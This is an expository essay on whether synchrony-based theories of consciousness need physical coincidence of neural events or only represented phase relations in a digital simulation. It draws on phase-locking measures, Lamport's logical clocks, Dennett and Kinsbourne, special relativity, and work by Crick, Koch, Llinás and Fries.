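# Physical simultaneity and represented phase: what timing-based theories of consciousness require of digital computers

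## Oscillations, phase and the steps of a digital computer

Several theories of consciousness treat timing as central. They hold that whether a person has an experience, or which features belong together within it, depends partly on groups of neurons being active in step. Consciousness here means felt experience, such as the smell of coffee or the pain of a toothache.

When two groups of neurons in a brain are synchronized, they can fire within a couple of milliseconds of each other. A program that simulates them can store each group's position in its cycle as a number, and the two numbers are equal when the simulated groups are synchronized. Nothing in the computer fires, and the processor may compute one number some time before the other. If consciousness depends on synchrony, does it require events that occur close together in physical time, or would the right relation between the two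 numbers be enough?

### Phase and time

An oscillation is a change that repeats. The voltage across a single neuron's membrane can oscillate, and so can the summed electrical activity of millions of neurons, which electrodes on the scalp pick up. In a rhythmic group, each neuron's chance of firing rises and falls over the cycle, so the group's spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) cluster in one part of the cycle but rarely all occur at the same instant.

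Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Discussions of synchrony and consciousness mostly concern gamma oscillations. *Gamma oscillations provide insights into cortical circuit development* places these between 30 and 100 Hz in the cerebral cortex, so each cycle lasts 10 to 33 milliseconds. Striped patterns evoke a rhythm of about 40 Hz in the visual cortex, which is a convenient frequency to use as an example.

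Phase is how far an oscillation has got through its cycle, given as an angle from 0 to 2π radians, or from 0 to 360 degrees. The phase difference between two oscillations is one angle minus the other. When both have the same frequency, a delay between them converts directly into an angle:

phase difference in degrees = 360 × frequency in Hz × delay in seconds

At 40 Hz one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so 1 millisecond is 14.4 degrees of phase and a quarter of a cycle takes 6.25 milliseconds. The same delay is a larger phase difference at higher frequencies. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, give the example of a 10-millisecond delay, which is 28.8 degrees at 8 Hz, 36 degrees at 10 Hz and 43.2 degrees at 12 Hz. At 40 Hz it is 144 degrees, not far from half a cycle.

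Converting a phase angle back to a time delay is less reliable, because angles repeat every 360 degrees. A phase delay of −150 degrees is indistinguishable from one of +210 degrees. At 40 Hz, delays of 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds all produce a phase difference of zero, so no one can tell from the two phases alone how far apart in time the matching peaks were. Researchers can sometimes recover the delay by comparing many frequencies, since a fixed delay makes the phase difference increase linearly with frequency. Bastos and Schoffelen warn that this works only under rather ideal conditions, where influence runs mostly one way and the signals are linearly related.

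### Synchrony and the phase-locking value

In research on oscillations, two oscillations are synchronous when the phase difference between them is stable. That difference is often near zero but need not be, so "synchronous" does not always mean "at the same time", as it does in everyday speech. Two groups of neurons that oscillate at 40 Hz and stay 90 degrees apart are synchronous, although one always peaks 6.25 milliseconds after the other.

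A standard measure is the phase-locking value, or PLV, which Lachaux and colleagues defined in 1999. Researchers record two signals, x and y, over n trials, and estimate the phase of each signal at the frequency of interest. For every trial they draw the phase difference as an arrow of length one, pointing at that angle. The PLV is the length of the average arrow:

PLV = | (1/n) Σₖ exp(i(φₓ,ₖ − φᵧ,ₖ)) |

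Here φₓ,ₖ and φᵧ,ₖ are the two phases on trial k, exp(iθ) is the arrow at angle θ written as a complex number, and the bars mean "length of". With four trials:

- Differences of 90°, 90°, 90° and 90°: the arrows line up, their sum has length 4, and the PLV is 4/4 = 1.
- Differences of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°: the arrows cancel, and the PLV is 0.

Real recordings fall in between. If one 40 Hz group leads the other by 2 milliseconds on half the trials and trails it by 2 milliseconds on the rest, the arrows point at +28.8 and −28.8 degrees, and the PLV is the cosine of 28.8 degrees, about 0.88. The PLV drops to about 0.31 when the lead and lag are 5 milliseconds, and to zero when they are 6.25 milliseconds. For gamma rhythms, a few more milliseconds of scatter can therefore turn strong phase-locking into none.

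The PLV does not depend on the size of the stable phase difference or the strength of the oscillations. A single trial always yields a PLV of 1, so small samples inflate the measure. A high value does not establish that the two signals influence each other. *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies* distinguishes the original measure, which averages over trials, from a common variant that averages over time points within one trial. With that variant, two unconnected oscillators score 1 if both run steadily at exactly the same frequency, because their phase difference never changes.

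Even a phase difference of exactly zero does not require one group to act on the other instantaneously. Bastos and Schoffelen note that it can arise when two groups influence each other with similar strength and delay. They also cite theoretical work according to which zero-lag coupling is much more likely when a third group relays signals to both.

Events can also occur together without a steady phase relation. Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort (2025), in *On CA1 ripple oscillations in rats and the reassessment of asynchronicity evidence*, compared ripples recorded within one hemisphere and across the two. Ripples are bursts of 100 to 250 Hz activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Within a hemisphere the ripples were phase-locked. Between hemispheres the phase-locking value (PLV) was 84.6% lower, yet the bursts still tended to occur together, and their amplitudes rose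 and fell together. A typical burst lasts 40 to 100 milliseconds, whereas one cycle at 150 Hz takes less than 7. The bursts on the two sides therefore coincided without a consistent phase relation between their cycles, so whether they count as simultaneous depends on the time tolerance used.

### What a synchrony theory of consciousness is

Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, describes conscious experiences as ones that feel some way for the subject. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish it from access consciousness, in which information is available throughout a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. The distinction matters for synchrony because an experiment might show that synchrony helps the brain combine or pass on information without showing whether it has anything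 to do with feeling.

A synchrony theory of consciousness makes synchronous neural activity part of the explanation of felt experience. Much of the motivation comes from the binding problem. Different neurons respond to an object's colour, shape and motion, so when several objects are in view, the brain has to determine which colour goes with which shape. The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed, as Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe it, that the brain combines the activity of such neurons only when their spikes are synchronized to within a few milliseconds. His proposal concerns perception, but in a lecture from 1997–98 the neuroscientist Andreas Engel connected it with awareness. He argued that awareness requires, among other things, the ability to make the contents of mental states coherent, that this ability depends on binding, and that brief, precise synchronization of neural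 firing is a candidate mechanism. A theorist must still specify whether synchrony is a cause of experience, a sign of it or part of what it consists in.

Von der Malsburg's proposal also needs something that responds differently when spikes arrive together. In a brain, this could be a downstream neuron. Two spikes may push it over its firing threshold if they arrive close together, but not if the effect of one has faded before the other arrives. A readout is a process of this kind, through which a phase relation affects the rest of the system.

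While the frequency stays at 40 Hz, a theorist can state the required precision as a time or as a phase, because "within 3 milliseconds" and "within 43.2 degrees" pick out the same cases, at least for spikes in the same cycle. In a simulation, the two descriptions no longer pick out the same cases.

### Stored state and simulation steps

A digital computer keeps its data as stored state, a pattern of physical conditions that the hardware holds until something changes it. Each element of the pattern is a bit with two allowed values, such as a low and a high voltage, and a string of bits encodes a number. A represented phase is a number stored this way that a program reads and updates as the phase of an oscillator.

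The bit pattern that stores a phase in a digital computer bears little resemblance to an angle. Nine bits can encode whole degrees from 0 to 359. In ordinary binary notation, going from 255 to 256 degrees flips all nine bits, while going from 256 to 257 flips one. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, report a distinction between analog and digital representation that fits this case. In an analog representation, a physical magnitude grows and shrinks with the quantity it represents. A digital representation encodes the digits of a number, so a larger phase need not correspond to a larger amount of anything in the machine.

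Programs change stored state through instructions. Advancing a phase by 14.4 degrees usually takes a few of them. The processor reads the phase from memory, adds 14.4, subtracts 360 if the result is 360 or more, and writes the new value back. A clock signal, a voltage that switches regularly between two levels, sets when the circuits take on their next state. Between these moments the voltages settle, and the circuits are designed so that the intermediate values don't affect the result.

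The clock signal is a real oscillation with its own frequency and phase, and it is easy to confuse with the oscillations in the model. A clock running at 3 billion cycles per second completes 75 million cycles in 25 milliseconds, the length of one 40 Hz cycle. The clock paces the circuits whatever program they are running, so its rhythm has no particular connection with a simulated 40 Hz rhythm.

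A simulation of oscillating neurons also stores a number for time. Suppose the program advances simulated time by 1 millisecond per step. Two 40 Hz oscillators that start at 0 degrees are both at 14.4 degrees after one step, 28.8 after two, and back at 0 after twenty-five. A simple program updates them one after the other, so briefly during each step only one of the two phases has been updated. If the program compares the phases only at the end of each step, they are always equal.

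That description doesn't specify how much physical time the twenty-five steps take. A fast machine might finish them in a microsecond and a slow one in a week. The stored numbers will go through their cycle every 25 milliseconds only if the program happens to keep pace with physical time. Campero and colleagues make the general point that models of digital computation count steps, however long each step takes. Inside the simulation, 1 millisecond of simulated time still corresponds to 14.4 degrees.

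### Computational functionalism

Whether the missing physical timing matters depends in part on what one thinks a mind is. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Chandaria and colleagues compare this to a heart, which is defined by pumping blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the roles that matter are computational. In Butlin's formulation, carrying out the right kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. This does not imply that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious, because the right kind of computation might be analog.

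What it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation is an old problem. Campero and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts is read as "true", and OR if 0 volts is. If any reading is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) answers that a computational property relevant to consciousness must hold because of the system's own organization, not an observer's labels. For the simulated oscillators, this would mean that a variable counts as a phase only if it functions as one, for example by changing what a simulated readout does next, whatever the variable is called.

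Someone can think that physical timing matters without rejecting computational functionalism. An algorithm is usually defined as a pattern of transitions between states, with no durations specified. Requiring synchronicity therefore conflicts with computational functionalism as strictly defined, but Campero and colleagues suggest that it is arguably consistent with the spirit of the view, because the idea of computation can be expanded to include timing. This seems right if hardware could meet the requirement by running at the proper speed, but it is less clear if two particular physical events must coincide.

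Chandaria and colleagues divide the case for computational functionalism into three claims: that the relevant dynamics of the brain are computable in principle, that simulating them is feasible on hardware someone could build, and that the simulation preserves whatever functional organization mental states depend on. The first two claims are easy to satisfy for a pair of oscillators, because the arithmetic is trivial. The dispute about synchrony concerns the third. If firing within 2 milliseconds is only the means by which neurons get their signals combined, a program that combines the right signals by comparing stored phases may have preserved everything relevant. But storing the correct phases does not by itself reproduce the 2-millisecond timing, which would matter if that timing is part of the organization on which experience depends.

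## Different meanings of "at the same time"

When a program updates two simulated oscillators in turn, both updates belong to the same simulated millisecond, but the processor carries them out in different clock cycles, perhaps a few nanoseconds apart. Whether they happen "at the same time" depends on which of several meanings the phrase has.

### Four relations

Two events physically coincide if the physical times at which they happen, t₁ and t₂, differ by no more than a stated tolerance ε, so that |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε. Two spikes 2 milliseconds apart coincide to within 3 milliseconds but not to within 1, so a claim of coincidence is incomplete without the tolerance. Coincidence is also not transitive. With a tolerance of 3 milliseconds, spikes at 0 and 2 milliseconds coincide, and so do spikes at 2 and 4, but spikes at 0 and 4 don't. A theory that requires a whole group of neurons to fire together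 must therefore specify whether every pair has to meet the tolerance.

Two events fall in the same clock step when they happen within one cycle of the signal that paces a circuit. Matherat and Jaekel point out in *Concurrent computing machines and physical space-time* that in a circuit with a single clock, the logical time of a computation is the number of clock cycles. To get a physical duration, one has to multiply that number by the average length of a cycle.

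Two events have the same simulated time when the model's time variable has the same value for both. The events can be simulated spikes or, by extension, the computations that produce them.

"At the same time" can mean that two events are causally independent, so neither can influence the other. This meaning suits a network of computers whose clocks disagree, because the messages between them may be the only evidence of which event came first.

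### Causal order without clocks

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined an order of events that makes no reference to physical time. He treated each computer as a process, meaning a sequence of events. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, in these cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes earlier in its sequence.
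- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In Lamport's causal terms, a → b means that a can affect b, and concurrent events cannot affect each other.

One of his examples uses three messages. Computer P0 controls access to a shared resource, such as a printer. P1 sends P0 a request (event a) and then sends a message to P2 (b). P2 receives the message (c) and sends P0 its own request (d). P0 receives P1's request (e) and P2's request (f).

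Here a → b and c → d because each pair belongs to one process, and b → c because a message connects them. So a → d, which means P1 made its request before P2 did, even if the network delays P1's request and P2's arrives first. In that case, if P0 serves requests in order of arrival, it will serve them in the wrong order.

Now suppose that P1's request arrives first. No chain of messages connects its arrival, e, with b, c or d in either direction, so e is concurrent with all three. This is true even if the message from P1 to P2 takes an hour, so that c happens about an hour after e. Although e is concurrent with both b and c, b happened before c. Concurrency therefore can't mean happening at the same time, because b and c would then have happened at the same time too.

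Lamport also showed how to number events consistently with this order. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's current number, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. In the example, events a, b, c and d get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while e gets 2 and f gets 5. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but an event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before one with a higher number. For example, e has a lower number than c, but neither can affect the other. The numbers also help with the delayed request. If P2's request overtakes P1's, P0 can tell from their numbers, 4 and 1, which to serve first, as long as it waits for late messages before acting.

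Whether two events are causally independent depends on which influences one includes. Suppose someone submits a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who submits a request on a second computer. The system may give the friend's request the lower number, because the phone call took place outside the system. Similarly, two simulated neurons with no connection between them are causally independent within the model, but in the hardware, updating one may delay the update of the other.

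### How the relations come apart

None of the four relations guarantees any other. In these examples, events count as physically coincident if they occur within 3 milliseconds of each other, and causal independence applies only to the signals or data mentioned.

| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical coincidence | Same clock step | A processor running at 3 billion cycles per second writes two numbers 1 microsecond apart, which is 3,000 steps. |
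| Same clock step | Physical coincidence | In a circuit running at 10 cycles per second, two input signals arrive 50 milliseconds apart within one cycle. |
| Physical coincidence | Same simulated time | A fast program computes simulated milliseconds 1 and 500 within a microsecond. |
| Same simulated time | Physical coincidence | A program updates one oscillator, the computer sleeps overnight, and the program then updates the other for the same simulated millisecond. |
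| Physical coincidence | Causal independence | A neuron's spike makes another neuron fire 2 milliseconds later. |
| Causal independence | Physical coincidence | Two unconnected computers each run a program, one today and one next week. |
| Same clock step | Same simulated time | Two processor cores on one clock run separate simulations that have reached different simulated times. |
| Same simulated time | Same clock step | A program updates two oscillators one after the other for the same simulated millisecond. |
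| Same clock step | Causal independence | A change in one logic gate causes a change in the next gate before the cycle ends. |
| Causal independence | Same clock step | Two cores that exchange no data each write a number, a thousand steps apart. |
| Same simulated time | Causal independence | A program uses one neuron's new phase to compute another neuron's phase for the same simulated millisecond. |
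| Causal independence | Same simulated time | Two unconnected model neurons fire at simulated milliseconds 10 and 400. |

Brains have no simulated time and, as far as anyone knows, no clock that paces every neuron, so someone writing only about brains can say "simultaneous" without choosing among all of these relations. Applying the same theory to a computer requires that choice.

### The time of a representation and the time it represents

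The number on a delayed request shows its place in the order of sending, no matter when P0 reads it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne applied a similar idea to the brain in *Time and the Observer* (1992), illustrating it with the letters of the British Empire. In their example, diplomats sign a peace treaty in Belgium on day 1, but British troops fight a needless battle in New Orleans on day 15 because the news hasn't reached them. A commander in Calcutta learns of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40. The commander can still work out that the treaty came first because the letters are dated. The day a letter arrives is the time of representing, and the date written on it is the time represented.

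Neural signals don't carry timestamps. Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that the brain could instead work out the order of events by comparing the signals' contents, much as a film editor lines up a soundtrack by matching it to the pictures.

They test the idea on an illusion called colour phi. In experiments that Kolers and von Grünau published in 1976, a red spot flashed briefly and a green spot flashed nearby, starting 200 milliseconds after the red one. People reported a single spot that moved across and abruptly turned green on the way. The brain had no information about green until the second flash, so the puzzle is how people could see the spot turn green before it reached the second position.

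On what Dennett and Kinsbourne call the Stalinesque account, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the experience until it has processed both flashes, then produces an experience of a moving spot. On the Orwellian account, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, the person first experiences two stationary spots, and the brain then replaces the memory of them with one of movement.

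A reaction-time test would not decide between the two accounts. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people who press a button as soon as they experience red would respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot follows. That result would appear to favour the Orwellian account, because normal reaction times leave little room for a 200-millisecond delay. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can answer that the brain began the button press unconsciously, in which case both accounts fit everything the person says, does and remembers.

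Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the two accounts differ only verbally. On their Multiple Drafts model, parts of the brain settle on contents at definite times, but there is no particular moment at which a content enters consciousness. Once the brain has concluded that the spot moved and changed colour, it doesn't need to represent the intermediate positions one after another. Over intervals of a few hundred milliseconds, they hold, the order in which we experience events depends on the order the brain represents them as having, and isn't fixed by the order in which the representations occur.

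They accept that timing matters in two ways. Timing can determine what the brain represents when it first detects something. For example, whether a spot seems to move left or right may depend only on which of two positions lit up first. A representation must also be ready in time to guide action. An accurate record of a missile launch is useless for defence if it arrives too late to intercept the missile.

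### Objections to Dennett and Kinsbourne

The conclusion is more controversial than the distinction. The philosopher Ned Block titled his 1992 commentary on the article "Begging the question against phenomenal consciousness", and the charge is understandable. To conclude that there is no fact about which account is right because no report or behaviour separates them, one must assume that facts about felt experience can't go beyond such evidence. Someone who believes in phenomenal consciousness may well reject that assumption.

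If other experiments showed that experience reliably begins when synchrony reaches a certain level, a synchrony theorist could propose to find out when it begins in colour phi by checking when synchrony reaches that level there. Dennett and Kinsbourne might respond that the other experiments also rely on reports, which can be interpreted in the same two ways. This doesn't seem to me to rule out the method in general, because researchers could first find support for the theory in slower events, where both sides agree about what people experienced, and then apply it to the disputed cases.

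The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued in 1981 that perceiving temporal order requires perceptions that occur in that order. In his view, to see one event precede another, a person must see the earlier event first, and that perception must affect the perception of the later one. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that once a local circuit has detected the order, the brain can pass on the result, such as "left to right", without repeating the sequence.

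In *The temporal structure*, Phillips holds that temporal properties are the only ones an experience manifestly shares with its objects. An experience of something red isn't itself red, but if Phillips is right, an experience of a long tone may itself have to be long. The comparison with letters may then mislead, because a short letter can describe a long war. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept something similar for longer periods. Someone who thinks "one, two, three, four, five", for example, thinks "one" before "two". The disagreement is about periods of a few hundred milliseconds, where introspection is unreliable.

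### What the distinction implies for synchrony

Even without the Multiple Drafts model, the distinction means that experiencing a flash and a beep as simultaneous doesn't imply that the neural events representing them physically coincided. In many tasks, people do no better than chance at judging which of two stimuli came first when the stimuli start about 50 milliseconds apart, or two full cycles at 40 Hz.

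Timing too fine for such judgments can still affect experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite a 1973 study by Robert Efron, in which people easily distinguished one sound, flash or vibration from another of the same kind that differed only in the order of its two parts. They could do this at a fraction of the interval they needed to say which part came first.

Synchrony theorists also needn't claim that synchrony represents simultaneity. In von der Malsburg's proposal, synchronous spikes indicate that a colour and a shape belong together. Someone could accept everything Dennett and Kinsbourne say about experienced time and still hold that experience arises only when certain neurons fire within 3 milliseconds of each other. Similarly, a film can tell its story out of order, but its frames must follow one another quickly for the audience to see motion.

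Another of Dennett and Kinsbourne's arguments bears more directly on synchrony. It concerns theories on which a content becomes conscious through a change of state in the cortex, without having to arrive anywhere, and they cite a 1990 paper by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. Scientists might time such changes to the microsecond, but Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that simultaneity across the cortex has no functional relevance unless mechanisms in the brain can detect it. In effect, they require a readout, and a program can meet that requirement without physical coincidence if a simulated readout compares two stored phases and responds to the result. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that experience depends on a physical property whether or not anything detects it.

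### Relativity and exact simultaneity

Could a theorist drop the tolerance and require exact simultaneity? Special relativity makes such a requirement hard to state, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Suppose that two events are simultaneous for one observer and lie a distance Δx apart. For a second observer, moving at speed v along the line between them, the time between the events is

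shift = γvΔx/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km/s. The factor γ is very close to 1 at everyday speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c. The table uses 15 cm, roughly the length of a human brain, and 30 km/s, roughly the Earth's orbital speed.

| Distance between events | Speed of second observer | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 30 km/s | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds |
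| 15 cm | 0.9c | 1 nanosecond |
| 10,000 km | 30 km/s | 3.3 microseconds |
| 10,000 km | 0.9c | 69 milliseconds |

Within a brain, even at 0.9c, the relativistic shift in simultaneity is about a millionth of a millisecond, far below a tolerance of a few milliseconds. Between computers 10,000 km apart, the shift at that speed is almost three cycles at 40 Hz.

Fast observers would also measure longer durations. For an observer moving at 0.9c relative to a brain, a 2-millisecond lag between two spikes becomes about 4.6 milliseconds, which exceeds a 3-millisecond tolerance. The 25-millisecond cycle stretches to about 57 milliseconds, so the lag remains almost the same fraction of a cycle. A theorist can avoid the discrepancy by stating the tolerance in the brain's rest frame, which is the frame of an observer who isn't moving relative to the brain. All observers can calculate what that observer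 would measure. This also works for distant computers if they are nearly at rest relative to each other.

Sinhababu (2023) explains in *Qualia share their correlates' locations* that, under relativity, two events can be simultaneous for every observer only if they happen in the same place. Neurons in different parts of the brain therefore cannot fire at exactly the same time for all observers, though all observers agree that causes precede their effects. *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity* (2010) concludes more broadly from special relativity that static experience is implausible and that experience is dynamic.

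The difficulty is greater for some dualists. In *Consciousness in a Space-Time World* (2007), Geoffrey Lee characterizes dualism as the claim that some mental events or substances are fundamental, so that non-mental ones don't constitute them. Sinhababu adopts this characterization and argues that dualists should locate experiences where the corresponding brain activity is. If such a dualist thinks experience depends on exact simultaneity, a law of nature would have to connect simultaneous brain events with a new fundamental event, and that law would have to specify a frame of reference. It would have to do so even if the experience is located in the brain, because observers don't all agree on which events are simultaneous, even when the events are only a few centimetres apart.

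In later work (2014), Lee gives a reason to doubt that instants matter much here. Neural firing takes time, and Lee holds that a felt property lasts for the same interval as its physical correlate. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a theorist has to choose a landmark, such as the peak voltage, before calling two spikes exactly simultaneous. It is hard to see why experience should depend on whether two peaks occur 10⁻¹⁴ seconds apart.

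### Which coincidence requirements survive

A requirement of exact simultaneity must specify a reference frame, because whether events in different places are simultaneous depends on the frame. Using the brain's rest frame makes the requirement coherent but far too strict, since the spikes of synchronized neurons are typically spread over milliseconds.

A requirement that events happen at the same time, within some tolerance, is well defined if the theorist specifies the events, the point in each event used to time it, the tolerance and the reference frame. For example, a theory might require two groups of neurons to reach peak firing within 3 milliseconds of each other in the system's rest frame. If the theorist also says which hardware events take the place of firing, engineers could check whether a particular computer meets a corresponding requirement.

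A theorist could also require two signals to reach the same readout within 3 milliseconds of each other, as measured by a clock at the readout. Because both arrivals happen in practically the same place, observers will agree about what the clock shows. This differs from requiring the groups to fire together. If group A fires 5 milliseconds before group B but its signals take 5 milliseconds longer to arrive, the signals reach the readout together even though the groups fired at different times. Conversely, if two computers 10,000 km apart send signals at the same moment, a readout beside one of them will receive them at least 33 milliseconds apart, because nothing travels faster than light.

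Causal independence can't replace physical coincidence, because events an hour apart can be causally independent, and synchronized neurons often influence each other. A theory of human consciousness can't require events to share a clock step either, if brains have no such clock. A program can give events the same simulated time at any running speed, but a theorist who requires only that no longer requires physical coincidence.

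## What timing-based theories of consciousness say must coincide

Synchrony theorists disagree about which events have to be synchronous. Some mean the spikes of individual neurons, some the summed electrical activity of whole regions, and some the arrival of signals at a shared target. They also disagree about whether synchrony is a sign of consciousness, a mechanism that helps produce it, or part of consciousness itself. They rarely say whether the events must coincide or whether the right relation between phases is enough.

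### Synchrony as a label for what belongs together

Von der Malsburg argued in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981) that the binding problem was hard for existing brain theories because they had no way to express which active cells belonged together. He proposed that correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals express this grouping. He also proposed that these correlations rapidly switch synapses, the junctions between neurons, between conducting and non-conducting states.

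Two signals can be correlated over a stretch of time at a fixed delay as well as at no delay, which suggests that von der Malsburg's theory is about relations between signals. But synapses read out the correlation, and a real synapse can respond only to physical signals that reach it within some short period. In his summary of the theory, von der Malsburg gives no timing tolerance and does not mention consciousness. *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (von der Malsburg, 2018) later identified the neural code with "structured net fragments", which puts more weight on patterns of connection.

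*Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990) turned the idea of correlated firing into a theory of visual awareness. In their account, attention selects a location in the visual field, and feedback then synchronizes the neurons that respond to the features of the object there, probably at 40 to 70 Hz. The object then enters working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds.

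Crick and Koch describe the oscillations as "semi-synchronous" and the neurons as firing "at about the same time", but give no tolerance in milliseconds. They say the phases must be synchronized for the oscillations to be effective, partly because spikes that arrive at a neuron simultaneously have a larger effect on it. However, they also say that the oscillations encode no additional information, except by joining existing information into a coherent percept. That role sounds more like a relation among pieces of information than a physical effect of spikes arriving together.

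Their main evidence came from the visual cortex of cats. Two neurons about 7 millimetres apart oscillated at about 50 Hz, and their activity was more correlated when one long bar moved across the visual field than when two shorter bars did. Researchers could measure no phase shift in many such pairs. Most of the cats were lightly anaesthetized, so nobody knew how aware they were, though alert cats showed similar oscillations.

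Even in 1990, Crick and Koch didn't think all visual awareness depends on this kind of binding. They tentatively suggested there is also a "fleeting awareness" that takes in much more of the scene but fades within about half a second. It would contain only features that the brain binds through inborn or heavily practised connections. If they were right, a system could have some visual awareness without the oscillations.

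In *A framework for consciousness* (2003), Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer considered synchronized firing sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness, but thought it probably helps one coalition of neurons win a competition with others. Koch expressed a similar view in a 2004 book, writing that synchrony increases the neurons' "postsynaptic punch" (quoted in Hunt and Schooler, *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, 2019). On this later view, synchrony amplifies signals, and something else makes the winning coalition conscious.

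In a 2001 review, the neuroscientists Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer suggested that synchrony in the millisecond range may be crucial for conscious processing, with roles in arousal, perceptual integration, attention and working memory. They and their colleagues had found that neurons in the two hemispheres of a cat's brain can synchronize with almost no lag, and that cutting the fibres between the hemispheres eliminates this synchrony.

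Pascal Fries, Engel, Singer and others studied cats with a squint, showing each eye a different image so that the images competed. They used the cats' eye movements to infer which image was winning. Neurons responding to the winning image became more synchronous and those responding to the losing image less so, while firing rates in the early visual areas hardly changed. This 1997 result is some of the better evidence that synchrony contributes something beyond firing rate. But it links synchrony with the selection of an image, and selection may come before awareness or have other effects besides it.

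### Local coincidence and lags across the brain

Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues come closest to explicitly requiring coincidence. In *The neuronal basis for consciousness* (1998), they explore the assumption that human cognition depends on the large-scale "temporal coincidence" of two kinds of activity in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex. Specific pathways carry content, such as information from the eyes, while non-specific pathways reach much of the cortex and are important for arousal. Both affect the same cortical neurons, which can act as coincidence detectors. In 2002, Llinás and two colleagues found that stimulating both pathways together in slices of mouse brain produced a larger cortical response than the sum of the two separate responses.

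This coincidence happens at the receiving neurons, and it doesn't require the whole cortex to peak at once. In the early 1990s, Llinás and Urs Ribary recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains and found that activity at about 40 Hz swept from front to back in 12 to 13 milliseconds, about half a cycle. The activity was coherent across the brain, although the front and back of the brain were almost opposite in phase. It was similar in waking and dreaming and much weaker in deep sleep, which fits a link with consciousness but doesn't establish what the activity contributes.

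Francisco Varela emphasized stable phase relations between brain regions. In a 2001 review, *The brainweb*, he and his colleagues argued that phase synchrony across several frequency bands is the most plausible candidate for the mechanism that integrates distant parts of the brain. He also helped introduce the phase-locking value, a measure of synchrony that doesn't require zero lag between signals.

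The phase-locking value involves a kind of simultaneity, because it compares the phases of two signals at the same time t. In a brain recording, t is physical time, but in a simulation it could be simulated time, and the formula would give the same result. The measure's definition doesn't determine which of the two a theory of consciousness needs.

According to Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including those for memory, evaluation and movement. Dehaene lists synchronized firing across distant regions as one of four "signatures" of consciousness. Hunt et al. (2022), in *Where's My Consciousness-Ometer?*, say these signatures are supposed to be necessary for awareness, not merely correlated with it. But even if synchrony always accompanies consciousness in humans, consciousness needn't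 consist in synchrony, and in this theory it consists in the sharing of information.

### Communication through coherence

Fries's hypothesis of communication through coherence, which he published in 2005 and revised in 2015, explains how a phase relation could control the flow of information. It is a hypothesis about communication between groups of neurons, though consciousness theorists have made use of it. Suppose that a receiving group oscillates at 40 Hz:

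1. In each 25-millisecond cycle, the receiver goes through a short period in which its neurons fire easily, followed by a longer period in which inhibition makes firing difficult.
2. A sending group fires a volley of spikes, which take some time to travel.
3. If the volley arrives in the excitable period, many receiving neurons fire. If it arrives during inhibition, few do.
4. A successful volley also triggers the next period of inhibition, which shuts out competing signals that arrive a little later.
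5. If the two groups keep the same frequency and a suitable phase difference, the next volley also arrives at a good time.

*Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* summarizes the central condition as inputs being particularly effective when their timing consistently avoids inhibition and matches excitation. In a passage that Hunt and Schooler quote, Fries says that without coherence, inputs arrive at random phases of the receiver's cycle and have less effect.

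Because spikes take time to travel, a group of neurons communicates best when it fires early enough for its spikes to arrive when the receiver is most excitable. Suppose that spikes take 5 milliseconds to reach a receiver whose excitability peaks at 25, 50 and 75 milliseconds. Group A fires at 20, 45 and 70 milliseconds, so its spikes arrive at these peaks. Group B fires at the peaks themselves, so its spikes arrive 5 milliseconds after them, when inhibition may already have set in. Group A communicates better, even though it never fires at the same time as the receiver.

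The best phase lead for the sender is the conduction delay converted into degrees, minus any whole cycles. At 40 Hz, the best lead for a delay of 5 milliseconds is 72 degrees. For a delay of 12.5 milliseconds it is 180 degrees, so the groups should fire in opposite phase. For a delay of 25 milliseconds it is zero, but each volley arrives one cycle after the sender fired it.

Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. In 2009, Georgia Gregoriou and colleagues reported that when monkeys attended to a stimulus, a frontal area that helps direct the eyes and a visual area called V4 became more strongly coupled, particularly at gamma frequencies. Activity in the two areas was offset by about 8 to 13 milliseconds, or 115 to 187 degrees of a 40 Hz cycle. They noted that this offset could compensate for the time signals take to travel and cross synapses, so that spikes from one area arrive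 when they have the most effect on the other.

Theoretical work also treats delays as useful. *Stimulus-dependent synchronization in delayed-coupled neuronal networks* calls conduction delay the key ingredient of a controllable communication channel. In the mechanism it describes, the level of input determines whether a group of neurons fires in synchrony, and therefore whether it passes its activity on.

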